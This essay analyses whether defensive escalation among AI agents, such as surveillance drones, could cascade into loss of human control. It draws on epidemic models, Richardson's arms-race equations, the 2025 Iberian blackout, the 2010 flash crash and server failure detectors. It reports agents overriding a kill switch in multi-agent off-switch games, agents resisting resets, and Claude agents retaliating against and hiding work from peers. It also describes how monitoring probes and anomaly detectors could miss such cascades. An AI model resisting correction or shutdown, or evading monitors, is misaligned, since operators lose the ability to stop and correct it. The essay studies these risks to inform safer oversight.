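| Set-up | R | Expected total, including the first |
|---|---|---|
| Seven observers | 1.05 | No fixed value |
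| Three observers | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| Seven observers that harden only 5% of the time after flagging | 0.105 | 1.1 |
| Seven observers that can't tell a hardened drone from a calm one | 0.175 | 1.2 |

In the last row, observers flag the hardened drone 5% of the time, the same rate as for any other healthy drone. The loop then dies out, even though the drones are as quick to harden as before. The fourth premise therefore depends heavily on whether defences are visible and look like a fault.

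The number of observers matters most in large groups. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026), a study of AI trading systems, calculates a similar product for harmful messages. On a forum where every agent reads every post, the number of readers grows with the group. Even the most resistant model in the study passed the threshold of 1 once there were more than ten agents. By the same calculation, 30 drones that all watch one another would have an R of 4.35, while drones with three observers each would stay at 0.45 regardless of the group's size.

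### Why a small group departs from the average

The expected totals in the table come from adding up the generations. One hardened agent causes R others to harden, these cause R² more, and so on, which for R below 1 gives

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R).

*Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* (Arinaminpathy and McLean, 2009) applies this formula to animal diseases that infect people, and it assumes a population so large that the supply of uninfected people doesn't run down. A group of eight drones is too small for that assumption to hold. At an R of 0.9, the formula predicts ten hardened drones, which is more than the group contains.

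Each drone that hardens leaves fewer calm ones to harden. The first has seven calm observers and hardens an average of 1.05 of them, but the second has at most six, so its average is at most 0.9. If each hardened drone has one independent 15% chance of hardening each calm one, and none recovers, an average of 3.3 of the eight drones end up hardened. The outcomes vary widely. In 32% of cases no drone hardens after the first, and in another 32% five or more end up hardened, including the 4% of cases in which all eight do.

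An R above 1 therefore doesn't guarantee a large cascade. Even with an unlimited supply of calm drones, a process with these probabilities would die out by chance about 89% of the time. An R below 1 doesn't rule out a serious cascade either. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) simulated false claims spreading among 32 agents and counted an outbreak when at least seven adopted the claim. In one series, outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs at an R of 0.64 and in 19.6% at 1.20, with no sudden jump at 1.

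They also tested six copies of the language model Grok 4.3. One agent started with a false answer, and they counted how many of its neighbours adopted it. The average was 0.67 with two neighbours, 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five. This was exactly a third of the neighbours each time, so the increase came entirely from having more of them. But on average the false answer never reached more than a third of the other agents, even when the first agent had converted 1.67 of them, because the agents most open to it had already adopted it.

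The researchers told each agent how reliable its own information and its neighbour's report were, and the model followed those figures in all 420 decisions. The one-third rate was therefore built into the design, so the test confirms the arithmetic but doesn't measure how gullible agents are.

Niu and colleagues also prove that extra links leave R unchanged if each agent has a fixed amount of communication to divide among its neighbours. This limit is unlikely to help against a defensive cascade, because a drone that stops sharing data falls silent for all its neighbours at once, and each can notice the full silence.

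### Recovery, correction and delay

Hardened agents may also relax, on their own or because a person resets them. A drone that stays hardened for half as long has about half as much time to alarm others, so its R is about half as large. The effect of a human correction depends on how many hardened agents it reaches and how soon.

Young, Ruschel and colleagues (2019), in *Consequences of delays and imperfect implementation of isolation in epidemic control*, worked this out for infectious diseases. If health authorities isolate a share *p* of the patients who are still infectious after a delay *t*, and patients would otherwise stay infectious for an average time *T*, the reproduction number falls to

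R × (1 − *p* e^(−*t*/*T*)).

Isolation can stop an outbreak only if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/R and patients are isolated early enough. In the 2014 Ebola outbreak in Sierra Leone, R was 2.5 and patients were infectious for an average of 12 days. If authorities could find 80% of patients, they had about three and a half days to isolate each one they found.

Suppose 21 drones all observe one another, which gives an R of 3, and a hardened drone relaxes after ten minutes on average. The operator can reset 90% of the drones that are still hardened when the correction arrives. With a delay of one minute, R drops to 0.56 and the process dies out. R is 1.0 with a delay of three minutes, 1.36 with five and 2.0 with ten. With the same operator and eight drones, R starts at 1.05, and the process would die out with a delay of up to 29 minutes. A procedure that works in a small trial could therefore fail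 in a larger group even if the operator responds just as quickly.

The comparison with disease is too favourable about resets. If the third premise holds, hardened drones are the least likely to accept a reset. If only 60% of them accept it, R can't fall below 1.2 in the group of 21, even with no delay. A drone that accepts a reset may also soon harden again, because it returns to peers that may still be hardened.

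An operator may also overlook the first step. Sahoo's scheme treats the mission as normal while more than 80% of the drones respond and behave as expected. If one drone of eight is lost, 87.5% remain, so on this measure alone, extra monitoring would start only with the second loss.

### Richardson's arms race

The reproduction number treats an agent as either calm or hardened. The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, described escalation as a matter of degree. His equations track the armaments *x* and *y* of two countries:

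d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

For agents, *x* and *y* can stand for how strong each one's defences are. The coefficients *k* and *l* are reactivity, meaning how fast each agent raises its defences in response to the other's. The coefficients *a* and *b* are restraint, meaning how fast it lowers its own, which in Richardson's version came from fatigue and expense. The constants *g* and *h* are grievances, or here any suspicion that doesn't depend on the other's defences. The two settle at a steady level if

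*ab* > *kl*,

that is, if restraint outweighs reactivity. Otherwise their defences can grow without limit in the equations, and in practice until both agents are fully hardened.

Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1, one agent has a grievance of 1, and the other has none. If each agent has a reactivity of 0.5, their defences settle at 1.33 and 0.67. With a reactivity of 0.9, they settle at 5.3 and 4.7, and with 1.1 they keep rising. A pair of agents can therefore be stable and still overreact badly to a small suspicion, much as 1/(1 − R) becomes large when R is just below 1.

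*Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, points out that an arms race can develop if reactivity outweighs restraint, even when both sides are content (both grievances are negative). Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is defensiveness.

Smith (2020) notes in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that adding a third party can destabilize a stable pair. If each agent has a restraint of 1 and a reactivity of 0.6 towards each peer, any two are stable because the product of their restraints (1) exceeds the product of their reactivities (0.36). In a group of three, each agent reacts to two others, so its combined reactivity of 1.2 exceeds its restraint and the group is unstable. A group of eight would be stable only if reactivity towards each peer stayed below one-seventh. Tests on pairs of agents could therefore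 miss an instability that appears only in the full group.

Delay can also destabilise a pair. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, analysed a version in which each side acts on information that is out of date by a fixed time, both about the other side and about itself. Even when restraint outweighs reactivity, the pair is stable only if the delay is short enough. For two identical agents their condition reduces to

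delay < π / [2(*a* + *k*)].

With a restraint of 1 and a reactivity of 0.5 per minute, the limit is just over one minute. Beyond it, the agents' defences swing further and further above and below the balance point. Stronger restraint shortens the limit, because an agent that relaxes quickly in response to old information overshoots too. An earlier analysis found a limit three times as long.

Richardson's model is more useful for organising the question than as a proven law. It fit military spending before the First World War very closely, but he had only four data points. Smith reports limited evidence of such stable relationships in later data. India and Pakistan seemed to follow one from 1962 until 1997, around the time both became nuclear powers. Two countries can also both raise spending for domestic reasons or because of a third country, just as two drones can both strengthen their defences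 against a jammer without reacting to each other.

Richardson said that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The Claude agents that ended their fights by recognising one another's instructions did stop to think, which in the model would amount to lowering *k* and *l* during the conflict. Fixed coefficients may therefore describe agents with simple automatic rules better than agents that reason about their peers.

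### When hardening becomes normal

As more drones harden, hardening starts to look normal and the calm drones begin to stand out. If a drone looks odd in proportion to the share of the other seven that behave differently from it, hardened and calm drones look equally odd when four have hardened, since each differs from four of the others. Once a fifth hardens, the calm drones look odder.

This slows the original loop, because each newly hardened drone is less conspicuous than the one before. But once six have hardened, they are suspicious of the two calm drones. If they shut the calm drones out, those two have a reason to harden that is unrelated to how a hardened drone looks. The process could therefore end through a different mechanism from the one that started it, and R measured at the beginning would not predict the end.

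A monitoring system could make the same mistake as the drones. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) describes existing tools that look for agents that behave differently from the rest. In a mostly hardened group, such a tool might flag to the operator the two drones that still obey promptly.

CASPIAN monitors the whole group instead of comparing individual agents with the majority. It estimates how strongly each agent influences every other through messages, shared memory, tools and actions, and raises an alarm when this influence grows and becomes more tightly linked. Venkatesh and colleagues designed it for harmful influence that spreads, so it may detect copied errors better than defensive escalation. Hardened agents ignore one another, so their mutual influence should fall, and a defensive cascade might not trigger the alarm.

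Agents may also respond to the number of hardened peers rather than to each one separately. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) measured how a small language model's chance of accepting a claim depends on how many of its ten peers have accepted it. As that number grew, the chance stayed low at first and then rose steeply. It passed 50% with about three expert peers or nine unreliable ones when the claim was a plausible forecast of the next day's temperature. In simulated groups of 30, claims of middling plausibility sometimes spread to nearly every agent and sometimes to hardly any, under identical conditions.

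If hardening has a similar threshold, R can be misleadingly low. Suppose a drone has a 2% chance of hardening when it sees one hardened peer but a 90% chance when it sees three. In a group of eight, one hardened drone gives an R of only 0.14. But if an attacker provokes three drones at once, four or five of the other five will probably harden too. Testers would miss this if they provoked only one agent at a time.

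In the experiment, agents instructed to be highly sceptical and independent, which Banerjee and Moghaddas call "hardened", never accepted the claim, however many of their peers did. Such agents would block the spread of a belief, but in the proposed loop they prompt the others to defend themselves.

### Copies that react together

The figures for eight drones assumed that each drone reacts independently, but copies of one model may all harden together. In the extreme case, there is a 15% chance that the other seven all harden and an 85% chance that none does. R is still 1.05, and the average number of hardened drones falls from 3.3 to about two. But the chance that all eight harden rises from 4% to 15%.

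The change would also come in a single step, so the operator would get no warning from a second or third loss. The calculations about delay assume time between generations, and here there would be almost none. An operator who looked only at averages would think the copies were safer.

Even a small difference in how much transmission varies between individuals changes the odds that it stops with the first one. *Same R0, Different Risk*, a study of drug-resistant bacteria in intensive care, compares two processes that have the same R of 0.908 but differ in this variation. Calculating from the study's figures, I get a 48% chance that the first patient passes the bacteria to nobody in one process and a 52% chance in the other.

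Real copies probably fall between independence and perfect agreement. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents on the same model started work on a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another, the company asked agents to each build something impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program. These agents could have discussed their plans first, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures. Anthropic concludes that a system is more prone to "sudden collapse" when its agents all make the same bet.

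Choosing a name differs from deciding that a peer is hostile, and these agents had identical or very similar instructions. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude. Drones in different parts of a valley would also see different things through their cameras. They would respond most similarly to a radio message they all received, and such a message is also the easiest input for an attacker to forge.

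Correlation can also help prevent escalation. In 85% of cases none of the identical drones escalates, and copies that share good judgement would all recognise a false alarm. The outcome for a group of copies therefore depends more heavily on one model's judgement.

### Models of errors that spread

The closest published measurements concern mistakes that agents copy from one another. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, a paper from March 2026, planted one false statement in groups built with six common frameworks and followed it from message to message. In their model, an agent that reads a peer's mistake adopts it with probability β in each round, and an agent that holds the mistake drops it with probability δ. A small error grows at first if

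βρ > δ,

where ρ measures how densely the agents are connected. If every agent reads every other, ρ is simply the number of other agents.

The fitted values of β ranged from 0.37 to 0.92, and those of δ from 0 to 0.025. Even at the highest δ, an agent would keep the error for an average of 40 rounds, so these groups hardly corrected themselves. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the false statement, including in some groups with a reviewer.

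Where an error started also mattered. In two frameworks where one supervisor directs several workers, an error planted in the supervisor reached all the agents, while one planted in a worker reached 10–16% of them. Later corrections left more to undo, because agents had built on the error for one round on average by step two and for almost four rounds by step six. Jamshidi estimated a much lower R of 1.08 for false claims in a group of six. Trust weights, outside checks and isolation together reduced it to 0.81.

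These studies make it plausible that something can multiply in a group of language-model agents, but their values of β and R don't apply to a defensive cascade. The studies measure how readily agents accept what a peer tells them, and hardening makes agents accept less.

The two processes may combine when the copied error is itself an alarm. Xie and colleagues found that when an attacker inserted a false statement as an ordinary message, it usually failed to corrupt the group's final result. When the attacker presented it as an urgent fix for a nonexistent security threat, it corrupted the result in 77–100% of runs in five frameworks and 33–47% in the sixth. These statements were about the agents' work, not their peers, but if a false warning about a peer spread as easily, many agents could become more defensive toward the same healthy drone even if none of them had observed it.

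## The same loop in power grids, markets and server clusters

Nobody has yet recorded hardening that multiplied through a group of AI agents. But protective devices in older automated systems have set one another off, and investigators have reconstructed some of these events second by second.

That seems to conflict with a table in *The Controllability Trap* that matches each of Sahoo's six failures with its nearest counterpart in traditional automation. The entry for cascade severance is "None". The table allows for imperfect matches, since Sahoo entered "Limited" for irreversible commitments and "Partial" for the operator's outdated picture of the agent. The paper's introduction makes a narrower claim, about traditional military automation. Its examples are a drone that follows waypoints, a pre-programmed targeting system and a conventional sensor network, none of which involves machines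 reacting to one another's defences.

We can use power grids, markets and server clusters to see whether the loop can occur without AI agents, though these systems are mostly civilian and so can't refute the narrower claim.

### Generators that disconnected to protect themselves

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the electricity grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. In its summary of the panel's final report, ENTSO-E (2026) attributes the blackout to many interacting factors rather than a single fault.

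One of those factors was a voltage feedback loop. Overvoltage protection disconnects a generator if the voltage where it joins the grid passes a set limit, because excessive voltage can damage equipment. But many generators also help hold the voltage down by absorbing *reactive power*, which does no useful work but raises the voltage where equipment supplies it and lowers the voltage where equipment absorbs it. When one of these generators disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose for its neighbours and pushed some of them over their own limits.

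ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) lists three main rounds of disconnections. At 12:32:57 overvoltage protection tripped a transformer near Granada, which cut off 355 megawatts (MW) of generation. Nineteen seconds later 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz, and a second after that another 928 MW began to disconnect in several provinces. Each round was larger than the last, which is consistent with a growing cascade, but three rounds are too few to estimate a reproduction number. By 12:33:19 the Spanish and Portuguese grids were losing synchronism with the rest of the European grid.

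Rooftop solar panels added to the problem in a way operators couldn't see. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, data from two manufacturers of inverters, the devices that connect panels to the grid, show rooftop systems switching off as the voltage rose. Local networks then drew more power from the main grid. This left some high-voltage lines carrying less power, which raised the voltage further.

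Some generation was lost for reasons other than protection. In the minute before the first large disconnection, big renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. These plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so a plant that halved its output also halved its absorption, even while the voltage was climbing. According to pv magazine, the panel could not find the cause of some disconnections because of gaps in the data. Protection clearly contributed to the collapse, but its exact share is uncertain.

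Some plants also disconnected too early. The panel found overvoltage limits set below the level the rules required, and some plants disconnected instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. These shutdowns were the grid's closest equivalent to false alarms, because the plants should have withstood the conditions.

Even with correct settings, generators would have had little margin before disconnecting. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt (kV) network to reach 435 kV at times, and generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The usual European ceiling of 420 kV would have left a margin of 15 to 20 kV.

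The US-based research institute EPRI describes a "voltage runaway", but treats Spain's frequent overvoltage disconnections as symptoms of a wider problem with voltage control. The two descriptions are compatible, because disconnections spread the overvoltage from plant to plant, and a shortage of equipment that could quickly absorb reactive power let it grow. The panel's simulations fit this explanation, since larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The loop was therefore dangerous because of both the state of the grid and the design of the protection.

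Operators could have connected more shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, but they had to do this by hand and did not have time. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when oscillations in the grid had lowered the voltage. Once the large disconnections of generation began, they had about 22 seconds before the grid lost synchronism with neighbouring grids.

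The automatic defence plans acted in time and worked as designed, but they were designed to make up for a shortage of generation by cutting off customers. Cutting off customers does not reduce excess voltage, and may increase it by leaving power lines more lightly loaded.

### Trading programs that stopped buying

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, that September.

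The fall accelerated in the market for futures on the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, when prices were already volatile, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts at first. They then sold to keep their holdings small, often to one another, so the same contracts changed hands repeatedly. The fund's program detected the extra volume and sold faster. Under a rule to sell 9% of volume, a rise from 10,000 contracts a minute to 40,000 increases sales from 900 a minute to 3,600, even if no new buyer has arrived.

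The high-frequency traders were limiting their own risk and followed the same strategy as on the three previous days, but the market around them had changed. A test of one such program on an ordinary day would probably have found nothing wrong with it.

An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange interrupted the fall at 2:45:28. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange's owner, CME, described a drop of 12.75 points, about 1%, in roughly half a second. The gap between the best buying and selling prices, usually 0.25 points, widened for an instant to 6.5. The safeguard paused trading for five seconds to let buyers return, and prices then began to recover.

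In individual shares, the trouble continued because automated traders withdrew. Many firms that normally offer to buy and sell shares all day had programmed their systems to pause after unusually large price moves. The pause gave staff time to check whether the data were wrong and how much risk the firm was carrying. But it also removed the firm's offers to buy, so the next seller got a lower price, which could trigger a pause at another firm.

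Some firms returned but traded less, and others stayed out. For some shares, the only quotes left were placeholders as low as a cent, which the firms posting them never expected to honour. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those shortly before, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

These pauses are closer to a defensive response than the futures traders' selling was. A firm saw an anomaly, suspected that something was wrong and paused trading, which made the market look more anomalous to everyone else. The evidence that one firm's pause led others to pause is weaker than the evidence for feedback in the grid. Many firms were watching the same fall in futures prices, which could have made them pause at about the same time, much as a jammer could make eight drones harden independently. The regulators' account makes some feedback likely but doesn't measure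 it.

Pausing helped in the market where the exchange stopped buyers and sellers together, but did harm in the one where firms paused separately, because buyers withdrew while sellers carried on.

### Slow servers that accuse healthy ones

Grid equipment and trading programs react to a voltage or a price, but servers in a cluster often check directly whether the others are working. Many do so through SWIM, a protocol with no central monitor. Each server regularly picks a peer and sends it a short message. If no reply arrives in time, it has several other servers try the same peer. If they get no reply either, it marks the peer as suspect and sends that status to the rest of the group. The suspect can clear itself by announcing that it is alive, but if the announcement doesn't arrive before a deadline, the group treats the suspect as failed.

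Under this procedure, an overloaded server can mistake its own delay for a peer's failure to reply. Dadgar, Phillips and Currey (2017), in *Lifeguard*, traced the problem through support requests from companies whose clusters kept excluding working machines. A slow server leaves replies unread, reports the peers that sent them as dead, and may then leave their corrections unread too. Its false reports can also lead healthy servers to declare other healthy servers dead. In a test with 100 machines, one overloaded machine caused some false alarms. With four overloaded, healthy machines wrongly reported other healthy machines hundreds of times.

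Lifeguard is a set of three changes to SWIM that make each server allow for the possibility that it is the faulty one. In the first change, each server keeps a counter that rises when it misses replies or other servers report that it may have failed, and falls when its checks succeed. The server multiplies its normal half-second wait for a reply by the counter plus one. The counter can reach 8, so a server that may be faulty waits up to 4.5 seconds.

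The second change gives suspects longer to clear themselves unless other servers independently accuse them. The deadline is

deadline = Max − (Max − Min) × log(*C* + 1) / log(*K* + 1),

where *C* is the number of further independent accusations and *K*, normally 3, is the number that brings the deadline down to its minimum. With 128 servers and the most cautious settings that Dadgar and colleagues tested, a suspect has about 63 seconds if nobody else accuses it, 37 after one further accusation, 21 after two and 10.5 after three. An overloaded server that isn't receiving messages won't hear other accusers, so it has to wait longer before it can declare a peer dead.

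Third, any server that checks a suspect tells it about the accusation, so it can answer sooner.

Dadgar and colleagues tested these changes on 128 members, repeatedly freezing up to 32 of them for periods between an eighth of a second and 33 seconds.

| Version | All false alarms | False alarms raised by healthy members |
|---|---|---|
| Original SWIM | 339,002 | 1,326 |
| Longer waits for replies | 229,574 | 436 |
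| Deadlines that depend on other accusers | 10,174 | 89 |
| Earlier notice to the suspect | 318,935 | 591 |
| All three changes | 5,193 | 25 |

The combined version of Lifeguard cut both kinds of false alarm by more than 98%. The typical time to detect a real failure stayed at about 12.4 seconds, although the slowest 1% of detections took around a second longer and the members sent 11% more messages. With less cautious settings, Lifeguard detected failures about 45% faster than the original, and healthy members still raised 68% fewer false alarms. A simple change to the deadline would have reduced either detection time or false alarms while increasing the other.

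The experiments fixed the number of frozen members in advance, so they don't show that excluding servers makes others slow. That could happen if the excluded servers' work moves to the rest. Suppose ten servers each run at 70% of capacity. Excluding three brings the remaining seven to 100%. If the group excludes a fourth, the remaining six would have to run at 117%, so they slow down and may begin to look faulty or accuse others.

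Some widely used programs limit exclusion for this reason. Envoy, which distributes requests among servers, can eject a server that behaves unlike the others, for instance by returning repeated errors. By default, it caps these ejections at 10% of the group. Other health checks can still mark servers as unhealthy, so Envoy also has a *panic threshold*. If fewer than half the servers appear healthy, it ignores health status and spreads requests across all of them, because the few that look healthy might fail under the full load.

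Netflix's Eureka keeps a directory of working servers, which report to it at regular intervals. If the reports fall below 85% of the expected number, Eureka enters *self-preservation mode* and stops removing silent servers, because a network fault is more likely than so many machines failing at once. The drawback of both programs is that some requests will go to servers that really have failed.

### How far the comparison holds

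The three systems match different parts of the proposed loop:

| Part of the loop | Power grid | Share trading | Server cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly noticed | High voltage | Sudden price falls | A peer's silence |
| Defensive response | Disconnecting | Pausing trading | Excluding the peer |
| Effect on correction | Disconnected plants couldn't help control voltage | Paused programs waited for their own staff | None shown |
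| Spread | Disconnections caused more disconnections | Likely, but not measured | False accusations spread, but tests didn't cover growth |
| Loss of control over the whole | Yes | For some minutes | Not shown |

Sahoo's "None" is therefore wrong as a statement about traditional automation in general, and "Partial" would be more accurate. In the Iberian grid, protection that made sense for each plant helped bring down the whole system, and people couldn't intervene in time. The narrower claim about military automation may still be right, because none of these cases tests it.

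Local protection, shared signals and speed all carry over to AI agents. An agent that guards only its own task can fail to account for harm to its group, just as a generator's protection does not account for harm to the grid. Agents also share networks, accounts and limits on outside services, and they can act faster than their operators. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources counts rule-based automation among the systems that repeatedly plan, act and observe, and says language-model agents differ in being general-purpose.

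AI agents differ from these systems mostly in their beliefs and obedience. Overvoltage protection reacts to high voltage regardless of the cause. SWIM records that a peer is silent but no motive for the silence, so a server never retaliates or disguises its work from a rival. The Claude agents that fought over a software project did both, though they also ended the conflict by explaining their instructions to one another. Engineers can correct a bad voltage limit by changing one number, whereas an AI agent's judgment of a peer may change after it reads a new message.

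The older systems don't evaluate their operators' orders either. A disconnected generator is unavailable until someone reconnects it, and a paused trading program resumes when its owner decides. These cases resemble an agent that has been locked out, not one that doubts an order or weighs it against its own beliefs. They therefore lend little support to the third premise, that defence makes an agent resist correction.

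However, the older systems suggest that the loop could need less than Sahoo assumes in the fourth premise. The generators near Badajoz only had to measure the higher voltage that resulted from the plants near Granada disconnecting. They didn't have to detect the disconnection itself or treat it as suspicious.

The same could happen to the surveillance drones if verification uses the radio network they all share. Two hardened drones that check every route change would add traffic and slow all messages. The other six might then mistake late replies for signs of a fault and begin verifying too, which would slow the network further. Each drone would be reacting only to the delay, so an observer looking for distrust of the hardened drones would miss the cause.

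## What it takes for people to lose control of a group

The loop's fifth premise is that a defensive cascade ends with people losing control of the whole group. In the Iberian blackout, the moment people lost control was obvious because the grid collapsed. That moment is harder to identify in a group of AI agents, because an operator can lose one kind of control over them and keep another.

### Contact, correction and stopping

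An operator loses contact with an agent when messages no longer pass between them. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals and mobile networks, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped and blocked traffic. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) presents this as an example of the danger when such cars lose contact with their remote support staff. Losing contact with a few drones may do little harm if they fly home when the signal fails.

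A correction can also arrive and have no effect on what the group does, even if every member obeys. Suppose the operator tells one drone to stop watching a farm, and it leaves at once. The drones' shared plan still requires a drone to watch the farm, so another takes its place and the surveillance continues.

The most serious loss is the ability to stop the group. The agents might have revoked the only administrator account and be running on several companies' machines, so no one person can cut the power. A single gateway, as in Anthropic's Fermat experiment, avoids this problem.

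An operator who can stop the drones but not redirect them still has some control over the group, though they can only let the drones carry on or end the mission. Under Sahoo's definition, however, all eight drones could already count as severed, because an agent is severed if it responds incorrectly to instructions. Cascade severance could therefore describe anything from a failed mission to a group that nobody can switch off.

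### The off-switch game with one agent

A group could also resist its operator without any defensive cascade. The argument for this builds on *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which models a robot that wants what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, propose the action and wait for the person's decision, or switch itself off.

Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that its action is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows which case is true and blocks the action only if it is harmful, waiting for the person's decision is worth 6 on average. The robot's uncertainty therefore gives it a reason to leave its off switch working.

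That reason weakens if the person often makes mistakes. If the person decides correctly only 60% of the time, waiting is worth 2, the same as acting, and with a less reliable person the robot does better by acting. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say a driverless car shouldn't offer an off switch to an unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool.

Good judgement may not be enough if the person lacks information. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues found that even an agent helping a perfectly rational person will sometimes avoid shutdown when the two know different things. The operator of eight drones similarly lacks some of the information the drones have, because no one can watch eight cameras at once.

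### Two agents that would each wait alone

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) extended the model to several agents, which choose at the same time and can't communicate. The agents and their human overseer all receive the same actual payoff, but the agents may disagree about what it will be, and each knows what the others believe.

An agent is individually corrigible if it prefers to wait when all the others are off. Agrawal and colleagues judge a group by its *Nash equilibria*, combinations of choices in which no agent would gain by changing only its own. A group is corrigible if waiting together is an equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium, each agent finds waiting at least as good as its other options.

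In their example, two agents each control one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager has a kill switch for both. An agent can launch its campaign and override the switch, wait for the manager's decision, or scrap the campaign. If only one campaign runs, each agent expects its own to gain 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. If both run, they share a budget, and the result is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. The manager knows the true values but sometimes makes mistakes, especially when the options are close in value.

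The table shows what each agent expects, with the first agent's figure first.

| First agent | Second launches | Second waits | Second scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent scraps its campaign, each agent prefers to wait, which gives it an expected payoff of 0.49 instead of the 0.48 it would get by launching. Both are therefore individually corrigible. If both plan to wait, however, the first agent can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching at once. The second agent then does better by launching too, since that gives it 0.10 instead of 0.03. Neither gains by going back to waiting, and this is the only equilibrium in which the agents don't choose at random. The first agent's expected payoff is then −0.10 and the second's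 is 0.10, whereas each would expect about 0.4 if both waited.

They override the manager because waiting would let the manager run only the other campaign, which each agent expects to lose money. In this model, an agent prefers to wait if

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β),

where μ is the value it expects its own action to add, σ² is the variance of that value, and β measures how error-prone the manager is. Here β is 1. For a campaign running alone the limit is 0.5, and 0.48 is just within it. But if the second campaign is already running, the first agent's launch replaces 40% of it. That adds 0.4 × (0.48 + 0.48) ≈ 0.38, with a variance of 0.32, so the limit falls to 0.16 and the agent is far above it.

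If the campaigns had separate budgets and their values were added together, neither campaign would affect the other's value. Agrawal and colleagues prove that in this case, individually corrigible agents remain corrigible in a group of any size. They call the case "knife-edge" because corrigibility broke down under many other ways of combining the values, including a sum with a small fixed bonus. Two drones that photograph different roads may come close to the safe case, but two that compete for one radio channel do not.

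### Losing control without a cascade

The two advertising agents disagree about which campaign is better, and each acts before the manager can choose the other's. Neither has noticed an anomaly or defended itself against the other. Strategy alone produces this failure. It shows that a group can resist control even though each member would accept it, but it does not support the loop's first four premises. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) had already pointed out that agents sharing a person's goals can conflict if they hold different beliefs about those goals.

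Suspicion could still cause the same kind of failure. According to the formula, the first agent would wait even with the second campaign running if it expected that campaign to be worth between 0.08 and 0.88. If an alarm about the second agent lowered this estimate to zero, the first agent would override the manager, even though its opinion of the manager hadn't changed. But the alarm might also make the first agent less certain, which would favour waiting.

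Fear of a peer matters more directly in an earlier version of the paper, where Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries' AI systems facing a cyber threat. Each system gets a payoff of 6 if both wait for their governments and 3 if both act without waiting. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Waiting together and acting together are both equilibria. A system does better to act only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to act. Two systems that trust each other would therefore stay under human control, but they could escape it if they became suspicious enough.

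Most of the model's results are limited to two agents with one overseer and fixed beliefs. Agrawal and colleagues note that letting agents communicate or move in turn could make the problem better or worse. The paper reports no test on language models, which may defer to people because of their training rather than because they compared payoffs. The model also assumes that agents can override the kill switch. If the advertising system required the manager's approval for every launch, the two agents would have to wait even if they wanted to act first.

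Rules about an agent's own subagents don't solve the problem either. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a condition that any subagents or successors an agent creates must also obey shutdown commands. This condition would cover an orchestrator's subagents, but not peers it didn't create.

### Measuring control

In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo argues that control is a matter of degree and that operators should measure it throughout a mission. The paper's measure for a single correction is the *Correction Impact Ratio*:

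ratio = actual change in behaviour / intended change in behaviour.

If the operator orders a drone to withdraw 10 kilometres and it withdraws 9, the ratio is 0.9. Sahoo would require at least 0.9 for large corrections, such as aborting a mission, and at least 0.6 for moderate ones.

The formula doesn't include time, so a drone that waited ten minutes before fully obeying an order would still score 1, even though such a delay is the first effect of hardening in the proposed loop. A drone that flew 10 kilometres in the wrong direction would also score 1 if evaluators measured only the size of the change. Sahoo lists the lack of a standard way to measure such changes as one of the scheme's limitations.

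The measure for the group is the *Swarm Coherence Score*. From time to time, the system sends each drone a *control probe*, a small, harmless correction that looks like a routine command, such as an instruction to turn a secondary sensor slightly. The score is the share of drones that respond correctly to the latest probe and behave in line with their last confirmed orders.

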